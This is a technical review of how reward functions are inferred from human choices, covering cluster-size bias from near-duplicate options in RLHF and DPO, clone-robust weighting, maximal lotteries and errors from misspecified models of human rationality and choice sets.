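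Procaccia and his co-authors note that enough alternatives can make the problem solvable. If rewards are weighted sums of features, choices between nearly identical options reveal the average weights. Near even odds, the Boltzmann curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so the probability that a person picks an option changes almost in proportion to their weights, even when those weights are large. For example, if 60% of people have a weight of 5 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −5, the average is 1. When two options differ by 0.1 on that feature, 52.45% of people pick the one with more of it. Dividing the 2.45-point excess over 50% by 0.1 and multiplying by 4 gives an average weight of 0.98. This method needs a lot of data, because it takes more than 3,000 answers to distinguish 52.45% from 50% reliably.

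Even then, pairwise comparisons don't show how divided people are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have weights θ and the other half −θ. Every comparison comes out at 50%, whatever θ is, just as it would if nobody cared. Similarly, the 60/40 population above gives the same result on every pair as one in which 20% have a weight of 5 and 80% don't care, because 40% on each side cancel out. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement reflects lasting differences, people without a preference who had to pick something, or both. Allowing people to answer "no preference" would help to separate these cases.

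### Three options and longer rankings

A third option can distinguish the two populations. If the options are at −1, 0 and +1 on the feature, only 0.7% of the 60/40 population pick the middle one, because almost everyone wants one of the ends. In the population where 80% don't care about the feature, 27% pick the middle one.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem from econometrics that, given unlimited people, one choice per person among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The options' features must vary freely over a region that includes zero, the weights must be independent of which options people see, and extreme weights must be rare enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) has a similar result for normal noise that is correlated across options. Nested logit uses this kind of correlation to represent similarity between options,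 and it can be identified from choices of the best of three options but not from choices between two.

The theorem about weights assumes that each person follows the Boltzmann model, so it can't show whether people choose by clusters. With one route on the left and three on the right, half the people go left if they are indifferent and choose by clusters, or if they follow the Boltzmann model and are evenly divided between strong preferences for left and for right. From that choice set alone, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model would conclude that people are divided.

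Chidambaram and colleagues also tested three-way choices on simulated annotators. Each annotator had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and gave one answer. For each personality, the table shows how often the best of the learned models predicted preferences correctly.

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, EM | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
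| Three-way choices, EM | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposites, as the theory predicts, but not with the third personality. Part of the gain may come simply because each three-way answer contains more information. The results were also still far worse than when the types were known, so identifiability with unlimited data doesn't guarantee good estimates from a real dataset.

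Rankings provide more information from each person. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves, where people disagree about which shelf it should use. Each person ranks a set of trajectories. The model treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices, first of the best trajectory, then of the best of the rest, and so on, all with the same reward function. A ranking is a form of repeated choice, and the learner can use it without knowing who gave it. From the rankings, the learner computes a joint posterior over the types' reward functions and shares, then picks the next set of trajectories to be as informative as possible about both.

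Myers and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that rankings of K trajectories are generally enough to identify M types if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down. Meeting this condition takes rankings of six trajectories for two types and eight for six types, which would be hard for someone watching a robot arm. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the original theorem gives every item a separate reward. When rewards depend on a few known features, shorter rankings may be enough, as the result for three-way choices suggests.

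## Do the same errors arise when language models learn from human preferences?

Developers who train language models on people's preferences also infer a reward function from choices, usually the choices of many different people. They begin by fitting a reward model. Annotators see a prompt and two or more responses, and each annotator picks a favourite. The reward model, typically a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, gives each response y a reward r(y). Training adjusts it to minimise

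−Σ ln( exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)) ),

where the outer sum runs over the recorded choices and the inner one over the responses the annotator saw. This is maximum-likelihood fitting of the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The developer then tunes the language model towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of response y, the ideal result is

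π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(b r(y)),

where a weaker penalty means a larger b. Near copies are very common in text, because there are many ways to word the same answer.

### Three responses instead of two

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three one-word guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still pick "dog", but cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A Boltzmann model with equal rewards predicts a third for each. A reward model fitted to the actual shares will therefore give "dog" a reward ln 2 higher than "cat", even though as many people prefer cats as dogs.

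With unequal groups, the error can reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of message and 40% want another, and nobody distinguishes between messages of the same kind. Every query shows two messages of the more popular kind and one of the other. The first two each get 30% of the choices and the third gets 40%, so the fitted reward is higher for the less popular kind by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29.

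This is the cluster-size bias again. One message of each kind would give the popular kind an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Doubling its messages subtracts ln 2, or 0.69:

ln(0.6/0.4) − ln 2 = −ln(4/3).

Tuning then magnifies the error. If the original model produces the popular kind 80% of the time and b is 10, the tuned model produces it only 18% of the time.

In practice, the mix of messages varies from query to query. Xu and colleagues assume that the original language model generates each of the k messages in a query independently, and that each is of the popular kind with probability ζ. They prove that with enough data the tuned model almost never produces the popular kind if the share p of people who want it is below

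F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

F(ζ) is the average share of popular messages in queries that contain both kinds. Other queries give no information about which kind people prefer. If the two kinds had equal rewards, then under the Boltzmann model people would pick at random, and so would pick the popular kind with frequency F(ζ). If people actually pick it less often than that, fitting the model lowers its reward, even if they pick it in most queries.

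At ζ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 for pairs, 0.6 for triples and 0.66 for sets of four, and it approaches 0.8 as the sets grow. Xu and colleagues report that in simulations with p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8, the tuned model consistently produced the less popular kind of message when each query had more than two messages. At these values, their theorem covers only sets of four or more, because p equals the threshold for triples and the two fitted rewards are then equal in the limit.

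For pairs, the threshold is 0.5 whatever ζ is, so the kind of message the majority prefers always gets the higher reward. For larger sets, the threshold rises with ζ, so the better the original model is at producing popular messages, the more likely the reward model is to give them the lower reward. The error would also change direction over repeated rounds. Once the tuned model produces mostly the less popular kind, new triples contain more of that kind, and a reward model trained on them would favour the popular kind too strongly.

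### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. For a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", they collected answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. It was told to imagine trying to learn about the question in 70% of cases and to look for a concise answer in the other 30%. The simulated annotators chose one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether they saw two responses or four.

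Each training set had 800 queries. In one set, each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and in the other, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The researchers then tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs and averaged the results over three runs. The model trained on pairs matched about 70% of the annotators' choices. The model trained on sets of four matched fewer than 50% and tended to give the higher reward to GPT-3.5's answer.

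The formula predicts this reversal, since ln(0.7/0.3) − ln 3 is −0.25. With three answers from GPT-4 in every query, more than 75% of annotators would have to prefer them before the fitted reward did. (The paper's own explanation contains a slip. It considers an annotator who picks the concise answer with probability 2/5 from a pair, and states that under IIA two more informative answers would raise this to 2/3. IIA implies a fall, to 2/11.)

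The experiment shows that the error still occurs in a large neural network, even though the network could in principle have learned something subtler than two numbers. The annotators were a language model given one of two instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence about how people choose. The researchers also put all the near copies on the majority's side, the arrangement that can reverse the ranking.

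### Does converting choices to pairs help?

Larger queries are not unusual. Xu and colleagues mention tools in which a language model suggests several replies to a worker, such as a customer-service agent, who sends one or writes another. As a possible fix, they propose splitting each such choice into pairwise choices, but they warn that this may have its own flaws. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of alignment research that draws on voting theory, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that developers often convert rankings of several responses into pairs.

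Whether the conversion helps depends on what the annotator provided. If the annotator only picked a winner, the obvious method is to record that the winner beat each of the other messages. In the triple, a person who wants the popular kind picks one of its two messages, which gives that kind one win over the other. A person who wants the less popular kind picks its only message, which beats both popular ones and so gives that kind two wins. The popular kind therefore has 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 wins for every 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 losses, and the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.8) = −ln(4/3), as before. Recording only one randomly chosen loser per query gives the same ratio.

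A complete ranking contains the missing information. A person who wants the popular kind ranks both of its messages above the third, which gives two wins instead of one, and the ratio returns to 0.6 to 0.4. The table gives the fitted advantage of the popular kind for each way of handling the data. The 60/40 population is the same in every row, and only the question and the calculation change:

| What the annotator gives | How the learner uses it | Fitted advantage of the popular kind |
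|---|---|---|
| Better of a mixed pair | One Boltzmann choice | +0.41 |
| Best of the triple | One Boltzmann choice among three | −0.29 |
| Best of the triple | Winner beats each of the others | −0.29 |
| Ranking of the triple | Every pair in the ranking | +0.41 |
| Ranking of the triple | A series of Boltzmann choices | +0.69 |

The last method, which Myers and colleagues used for robot trajectories, gets the direction of the advantage right but overstates its size, giving ln 2 instead of ln 1.5. A ranking therefore prevents a reversal in this example, but its pairs match the answers to ordinary comparisons only if the learner treats them as ordinary comparisons.

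### When reward is a log-probability

Some training methods fail even with ordinary pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce a language model that reflects the variety of people's preferences, so in the 60/40 population the model should produce the two kinds of message 60% and 40% of the time. The method has no separate reward model and instead defines a message's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the language model produces it.

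Suppose there are 10 possible messages of the popular kind and 100 of the other. When shown one of each, people pick the popular message 60% of the time, so the method makes each popular message 1.5 times as probable as each of the others. The popular messages then have a total weight of 10 × 1.5 = 15, against 100 for the others, so the model produces the popular kind only 13% of the time. With 10 messages of each kind, the model would produce the popular kind 60% of the time, as intended.

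Here, the copies that matter are all those the language model could write, and there may be an enormous number of them even if annotators see only two responses at a time. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which trains a model to make each preferred response more probable than its rival by a fixed margin, has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues infer that both methods favour long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten, so the longer idea can dominate even if 60% of people prefer the shorter one. Xu and colleagues don't test this prediction on real language models.

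Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that also skips the separate reward model, avoids the problem when each query has only two responses. Its implied reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for that response to the original model's. If an idea has a hundred wordings, both models spread their probability over all of them, so the number of wordings cancels out in the ratio. With three or more responses per query, DPO fails in the same way as the standard method, because it fits the same Boltzmann choice probabilities.

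### Clones in pairwise data

Comparing only two answers at a time prevents near copies from crowding a single query, but a dataset can still contain many comparisons that involve near copies of one answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang study how these copies affect the fitted rewards. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer sufficiently close to an existing one gives it almost the same reward and leaves every other reward almost unchanged. Their definition assumes enough data for the observed win rates to equal the true ones, because with less data a clone could add useful information.

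Clones do little harm if all the comparisons come from one person who follows the Bradley–Terry model. The person's true rewards reproduce the win rate of every pair, including pairs with a clone, so they remain the best fit however often each pair appears. Only the regularisation term, a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing too large, can shift the fitted rewards slightly. Clones also do little harm when the 60/40 population compares pairs, because two reward values reproduce all of its win rates.

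The trouble starts when a population is mixed in such a way that no single reward function reproduces all the win rates. The fit is then a compromise between pairs, and adding copies of an answer gives its pairs more influence. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what the compromise preserves. Without regularisation, each answer x satisfies

average of p(x beats y) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

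where both averages run over all the answers y in the dataset, and p is the observed win rate. The right-hand side increases with r(x), so the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average win rates. Regularisation doesn't change that order. Voting theorists know the average win rate as the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores a candidate by how often voters place it above the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to Zermelo, well before anyone applied it to language models.

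An answer's average win rate depends on the answers it is compared with. The proof that the standard method isn't robust uses three answers, a, b and c, and three types of people, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The first type assigns rewards of ln 100, ln 10 and 0 to a, b and c. The second assigns ln 10, 0 and ln 100, and the third assigns 0, ln 100 and ln 10. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time. No reward function can reproduce these win rates, because they form a cycle.

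The proof then adds an exact copy of c. Recomputing the win rates confirms its result, and solving the equation above without regularisation also gives the fitted rewards:

| Answer | Average win rate, no copy | Fitted reward, no copy | Average win rate, with copy | Fitted reward, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| c | 0.47 | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.09 |

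The top-ranked answer changes from a to b, although nobody's preferences have changed. The extra copy of c gives a and b each another comparison with c, and b usually wins this comparison while a narrowly loses it. If the dataset contains five copies of c in all, a falls to last place.

This error mainly affects the copied answer's rivals, raising the rewards of some and lowering those of others, while the copied answer's own reward barely changes. In larger queries, by contrast, copies of an answer lowered its own reward by the logarithm of their number, even if the population had only two types.

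According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, so the fit ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win. This ranking is still sensitive to clones. In the example, each answer initially wins one contest, but adding the copy gives b a second win and puts it first.

### Voronoi weights

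Exact copies are easy to merge before training. For approximate copies, Procaccia and his co-authors propose weighting every answer in the dataset by the size of its Voronoi cell, the set of possible answers closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. They multiply each pair's term in the training loss by the weights of its two answers.

In their example, three answers are at corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395 and the answer at (1, 1) keeps 0.025. This very uneven split hardly matters, because people value two such similar answers almost equally. The pair's combined weight is 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone, and this increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original.

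The fitted rewards now rank answers by a weighted average win rate. The researchers prove that the method is robust to approximate clones, provided that each person's rewards for similar answers are similar. In the example with a, b and c, adding an exact copy of c would split c's weight between the two, and a would stay first.

Like LESS, the method corrects for crowding with a measure of similarity that the designer has to choose. Here the designer must choose a distance between texts and define the space of all possible answers. Equal volumes of that space then count equally, whether or not they contain anything a person would want to read. A bizarre answer far from all the others would have a large cell, so comparisons with it would strongly influence the rewards of all the other answers. The researchers note that other weighting schemes would also work and suggest comparing them.

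### "Describe Paris"

The case study uses descriptions of Paris that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote with a focus on food, art or romance. The same model simulated three types of annotator in the proportions 40%, 30% and 30%. Each type really liked one topic, was mildly interested in another and very uninterested in the third, in the same cyclic pattern as the proof. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near copies of those about food. Both datasets had 1,000 comparisons.

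The researchers trained neural networks to predict rewards from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. These topics correspond to a and b in the proof, so the change matched the prediction. With Voronoi weights, the average rewards stayed roughly the same.

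This shows that the effect doesn't depend on exact copies or on annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. But the researchers designed the population to produce the effect, and they say the study doesn't show how common clones are in practice. They expect answers to an ordinary request to describe Paris to fall less neatly into topics, and they leave to later research the questions of how often clones occur and which populations make them harmful.

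Halpern and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, argue that we should expect near copies because a language model concentrates its probability on a few ways of answering. A sample of responses therefore contains many variants of each, and the number of variants depends on the sampling as much as on what people like. This is a good reason to look for clones in real datasets, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much error they cause.

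The theory also assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but annotators often see newly generated responses that appear only once. Procaccia and his co-authors suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative. This would give each alternative more data, but someone would have to decide which responses belong together.

### Maximal lotteries

Another remedy is to stop using a single reward function. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose training a language model to follow maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each pick a response, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer their response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A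 maximal lottery is a way of randomising that no opponent can beat on average. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it.

For the cycle between a, b and c, the lottery assigns 42% to a, 15% to b and 42% to c. Adding a copy of c leaves the figures for a and b unchanged, and the two copies of c share its 42%. The rule doesn't require a measure of distance between texts, because it depends only on which texts beat which.

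Existing methods called Nash learning from human feedback can approximate this rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one that has the language model generate several responses to a prompt and rewards each one according to its average win rate against the others. This resembles the Borda count, except that the competing responses come from the model being trained instead of a fixed dataset. Copies of an answer therefore affect the rewards only to the extent that the model currently produces them.

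The experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours. Two fifths of the population ranked red first, then green, then blue, and three fifths ranked blue first, then red, then green. When only red and blue were available, the model learned to answer "blue" under both the standard method and the lottery method. When green was included, the model trained with the standard method answered "red", while the one trained with the lottery method still answered "blue".

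Everyone in this population ranks green immediately below red, so in voting theory green is a clone of red. Adding green helps red because red wins every comparison between them. The result looks like the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar one more popular, but nobody in this population changes their mind about red and blue. The change comes entirely from how the standard method combines their answers.

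Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe this as a violation of IIA, whereas Xu and colleagues criticize the standard method for assuming IIA. Both are correct, because the term has two meanings. In Luce's sense, the one used so far, IIA is a condition on choice probabilities, and the fitted Boltzmann model satisfies it. In voting theory, IIA requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, and the Borda count violates this condition.

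The colour experiment is small, with a single prompt and three possible answers. The researchers also removed the penalty for diverging from the original model, which makes the contrast with the standard method as sharp as possible. For open-ended text, a developer would still have to predict which of two new responses people prefer, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues call estimating these preferences a central difficulty.

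Maximal lotteries also differ from other methods in what they give a divided population. In the 60/40 population, the majority's kind of message wins every time, however mild the majority's preference and however strong the minority's. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those a narrow majority supports, and critics object that this rewards blandness. Inclusive learning aims to give each group its share. Robustness to clones doesn't determine which of these is right, and a lottery still gives developers no estimate of how strong anyone's preferences are.

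## How much does this error matter beside other errors in the model of the person?

In the examples so far, the learner was wrong only about how similar options compete. A real learner will also be wrong about how reliably people choose, which options they noticed and how far ahead they plan. Several studies from 2020 to 2024 examined these other errors, mostly in simulations. None of them varied the cluster weights, so the comparisons below between these errors and the error from near copies are inferences.

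It helps to know how much harm near copies can do. If people choose by clusters, a Boltzmann learner with enough choices from one set, and a reward function that can give each cluster any value, underrates each cluster by (1/β) ln n_c. A robot that acts on these rewards picks cluster a instead of the best cluster b only if

R(b) − R(a) ≤ (1/β) ln(n_b / n_a).

The left-hand side is what the person loses. At β = 1, the loss is at most 1.10 with one route on the left and three on the right, 2.30 with ten on the right, and 6.9 with a thousand. This limit holds only in the room where the learner saw the choices. The same error can cause a larger loss elsewhere, for example if the learner concludes that an indifferent person likes walking on rugs.

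### Misjudging how reliable people are

Designers often set β to 1 or another convenient value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in simulated grid worlds, overestimating β harmed reward learning much more than underestimating it did.

The rug example shows why. Suppose someone protects the rug but has a β of only 0.25. They take the long route on about five trips out of eight and cross the rug on the other three. An observer who starts from even odds reaches these conclusions:

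| Assumed β | Odds after eight trips |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1 for "protects the rug" |
| 0.25 (correct) | 1.8 to 1 for "protects the rug" |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 for "protects the rug" |
| 3 | 14 to 1 for "does not care" |

If the observer assumes a β of 3, each detour favors "protects the rug" by 21 to 1, but each crossing counts against it by 385 to 1, because the observer thinks someone protecting the rug would almost never cross it by mistake. An observer who assumes too low a β still moves toward the right conclusion, but slowly.

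Ghosal and colleagues support their advice to err towards a low β with three propositions. Two of them are that a higher assumed β makes the robot more confident, and that after a suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The other is that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. Its proof leaves out the normaliser, and the claim is false in general. For example, if a perfect chooser slightly prefers the left option, the hypothesis that they strongly prefer it makes their choice more probable than the true preference does, at any finite β above zero. The simulations also support the advice, so it doesn't depend on this proposition.

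They studied calibration as a remedy. The experimenter gives a person a known reward function, watches what the person chooses and fits β to those choices. In the simulations, the robot fitted β to five answers for each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown one from five more answers. The fitted β did about as well as the true β, and much better than the default of 1 when people were very noisy.

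A fitted β can also compensate for some systematic biases. It reduced the robot's losses when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help when they were optimists or pessimists, who misjudge the chances of good and bad outcomes. For them, the best-fitting β varied widely from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on some rewards didn't work for others.

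Near copies should cause the same problem. Suppose an experimenter calibrates someone who follows the cluster model with β = 1 in the room with one route on the left and three on the right. If the assigned reward favours the left by 1.10, the person goes left 75% of the time, and the Boltzmann model fits this with β = 2. If the assigned reward favours the right by 1.10, the person goes right 75% of the time. Choosing at random among the four routes would give the same percentage, so the Boltzmann model fits this with β = 0. Fitting it to both sets of choices together gives β = 1.28. At that value, the Boltzmann learner's extra factor in favour of "prefers left" is 1.87 per trip, up from 1.67, so calibration makes the bias slightly worse. The cluster model fits both sets with β = 1. The experimenter could therefore detect mishandled copies by comparing the values of β fitted under different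 known rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small user study. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

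Their simulations qualify the earlier finding by Jeon and colleagues that a robot should begin with demonstrations. When people are very noisy, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if β is the same for both. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of many uninformative trajectories, but a robot asking for a comparison can leave these out of the pair it offers. Comparisons between two distinct options also avoid the cluster-size bias, so a designer who distrusts both β and the cluster weights has two reasons to use them.

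### Treating biased people as merely noisy

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a wider range of biases. They started with the Bellman equation, the standard rule for calculating a state's value from the immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. They then changed one part of it at a time to simulate people who, for example, plan only a few steps ahead, overestimate their control over chance, or feel losses more than gains. Their main tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The score was the average of −ln of the probability the learner gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

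For every type of bias but one, there was some strength at which a learner that knew the bias could infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, for example, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of what they wanted, so the learner could infer almost nothing from their behaviour. It scored 1.383, when pure guessing among the four reward functions would score 1.386. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner's score improved to 0.690.

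By contrast, when the learner assumed that biased people followed the Boltzmann model, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. A Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are worth about the same to them.

Some of this harm may come from the wrong β. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10 in that comparison, and Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting β helps when people are short-sighted. But they still often found a large gap between the fitted Boltzmann model and the correct model of the bias.

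Near copies can also make inference worse than the prior. Suppose people follow the cluster model, half of them prefer the left and half the right, and each makes ten trips. The table gives the average score on the same scale:

| Learner | Three routes on the right | A hundred routes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster model | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Boltzmann model | 0.61 | above 2.6 |
| Keeps the prior | 0.69 | 0.69 |

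The Boltzmann learner gains little from watching ten trips when there are three routes on the right, but with a hundred routes there, it becomes confident that nearly everyone prefers the left. In this example, a large enough difference in cluster size does the same kind of harm as an unmodelled bias.

Chan and colleagues also found that, in many of their tests, a learner that modeled the right type of bias but at the wrong strength still did much better than a Boltzmann learner. This could hold even when the learner modeled the wrong kind of short-sightedness, assuming that people discount the future steeply when they really stop planning after a few steps.

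The nearest equivalent for copies is nested logit with the wrong μ, the exponent that sets how much copies count. For an indifferent person choosing between one route and three, the error in the inferred preference is the difference between the assumed and the true μ, times ln 3, divided by β. A designer who knows only that μ lies between 0 and 1 can assume 0.5, which limits the error to 0.55 at β = 1. Assuming 0 or 1 risks an error of 1.10.

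### Options the person never considered

In the rug example, an observer who doesn't know that the hallway door is locked learns too little from the long route. Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error "choice-set misspecification". They give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

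This error fits the formula for cluster weights. Give every option the person considered a weight of 1, and every option they never considered a weight of 0. Write v for the person's true weights and w for the weights the learner assumes, so that the ratio of normalisers under a hypothesis θ is

N(θ) = Σ w_k e(k) / Σ v_k e(k).

The learner's Bayes factor for θ₁ over θ₂ is again the correct one multiplied by N(θ₂)/N(θ₁). For the locked hallway, N is 4.9 if the person protects the rug and 2.2 if they don't care about it. The ratio is therefore 0.45, so the learner gets a Bayes factor of 1.5 instead of the correct 3.3.

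What changes is the limit on the error. When the learner miscounts copies, N must lie between the smallest and largest cluster size. When the true weight of an option is zero, N has no upper limit, because a hypothesis can give that option any reward at all. Suppose someone doesn't know that there is a way round on the right, so they always go left and their trips reveal nothing about which side they prefer. A learner that has the right cluster weights but assumes the person considered both sides multiplies the odds of "prefers left" by 3 on every trip. The table compares this with miscounted copies:

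| Learner's mistake | Extra factor per trip, β = 1 | β = 2 | Limit as β grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts three routes on the right separately | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Counts a hundred routes on the right separately | 2.9 | 8.3 | 100 |
| Assumes the person considered the right | 3 | 9 | none |

In this example, overlooking one fact about what the person knew does slightly more damage than miscounting a hundred copies.

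Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure how much reward a robot loses by acting on the belief it forms with the wrong choice set, instead of the belief it would have formed with the right one. They used four grid worlds with patches of lava, and tried six pairs of choice sets for each kind of error in each world. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set.

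| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Did the person consider the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The worst case arises when the person picks the least bad of several poor options, and that option is the worst on the robot's list. The robot then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they do want, for example that they want to walk through lava. But the average loss of 2.059 depends on a few extreme cases. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, and the largest was 24.7. With 24 cases and a standard deviation of 6.4, the average is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero.

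They also prove that the expected loss is zero under certain conditions, chiefly that the person would make the same choice from either set, and that the robot's set and the person's are as likely to be swapped as not. This explains why the first two rows mirror each other. Real errors will rarely be so symmetrical, because a robot usually lists many movements that a person would never think of, and seldom leaves out ones the person would consider.

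Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set. That advice is risky when the added options are near copies of existing ones. The sets in their study contained only demonstrations that were optimal for some reward function, so a larger set added real alternatives. Adding 97 more routes on the right also enlarges the set, but if people choose by clusters, it only strengthens the bias.

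### How large an error in the reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved a negative and a positive theorem about how errors in the model of the person affect the inferred reward, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For the negative theorem, they take any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only in a tiny region around each action in the demonstrations. The researchers call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

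The positive theorem needs the log-likelihood of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at least at some minimum rate c. On average, the squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × KL(true choice probabilities, assumed choice probabilities),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the true reward. The theorem sets aside the error that comes from having little data.

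The positive theorem covers a cluster-weight error if rewards are weighted sums of features, the weights stay within a bounded range and the features vary enough to identify the weights. For an indifferent person in the four-route room, the true probability of going left is 0.5 and the Boltzmann model predicts 0.25, so the divergence is 0.14. The lowest curvature between the true preference and the inferred one is 0.19, which limits the reward error to 1.24, and the actual error is 1.10. So near copies don't turn a tiny modelling error into a huge reward error. When clusters differ greatly in size and the reward error is large, the model's predictions are also far off, and a designer could notice this by testing the predictions on people with known rewards.

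The experiments in the paper agree with the positive theorem. In grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error shrank as the model of the person improved. One test used recordings of ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. This is an easy kind of improvement because each step moves the model straight towards the right answer. A designer who corrects the cluster weights but leaves β too high cannot be sure that the reward error will shrink.

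In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied which errors leave the conclusions intact. They assumed a learner that sees the person's exact choice probabilities, as if it had unlimited data. In their framework, a model that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model always recovers the best course of action if and only if people have some chance of taking every action and the best actions are always the most probable. To recover the full ranking of courses of action, the model can be wrong only about β.

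Someone who follows the cluster model picks a particular option from cluster c with probability proportional to exp(β R(c)) / n_c. The first condition, that the best option is the most probable one, therefore holds only if the best option's cluster b has a reward R(b) that exceeds R(a) by more than (1/β) ln(n_b / n_a) for every other cluster a. In the four-route room, a person who prefers the right meets this condition at β = 1 if the preference exceeds 1.10.

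Even after passing the test, the robot can still rank its options wrongly. In the room with one route on the left, one across the rug and ten on the right, let the rewards for going left, across the rug and right be 1, 0 and 4. The Boltzmann learner infers 1, 0 and 1.7, which correctly puts right first. Suppose the way to the right is blocked half the time, and a robot that tries it and finds it blocked has to cross the rug. Trying it is worth 2 on average, but the robot calculates 0.85, which is less than the 1 for going left, so it goes left.

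This framework treats errors in β as harmless, whereas Ghosal and colleagues found them very harmful. Both results can hold. With unlimited data and rewards of any size, a wrong β rescales the inferred rewards without changing their ranking. With only five answers or a short list of hypotheses, the learner can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, and a few mistakes by the person can mislead it. More data therefore removes much of the harm from a wrong β, but not the harm from wrong cluster weights.

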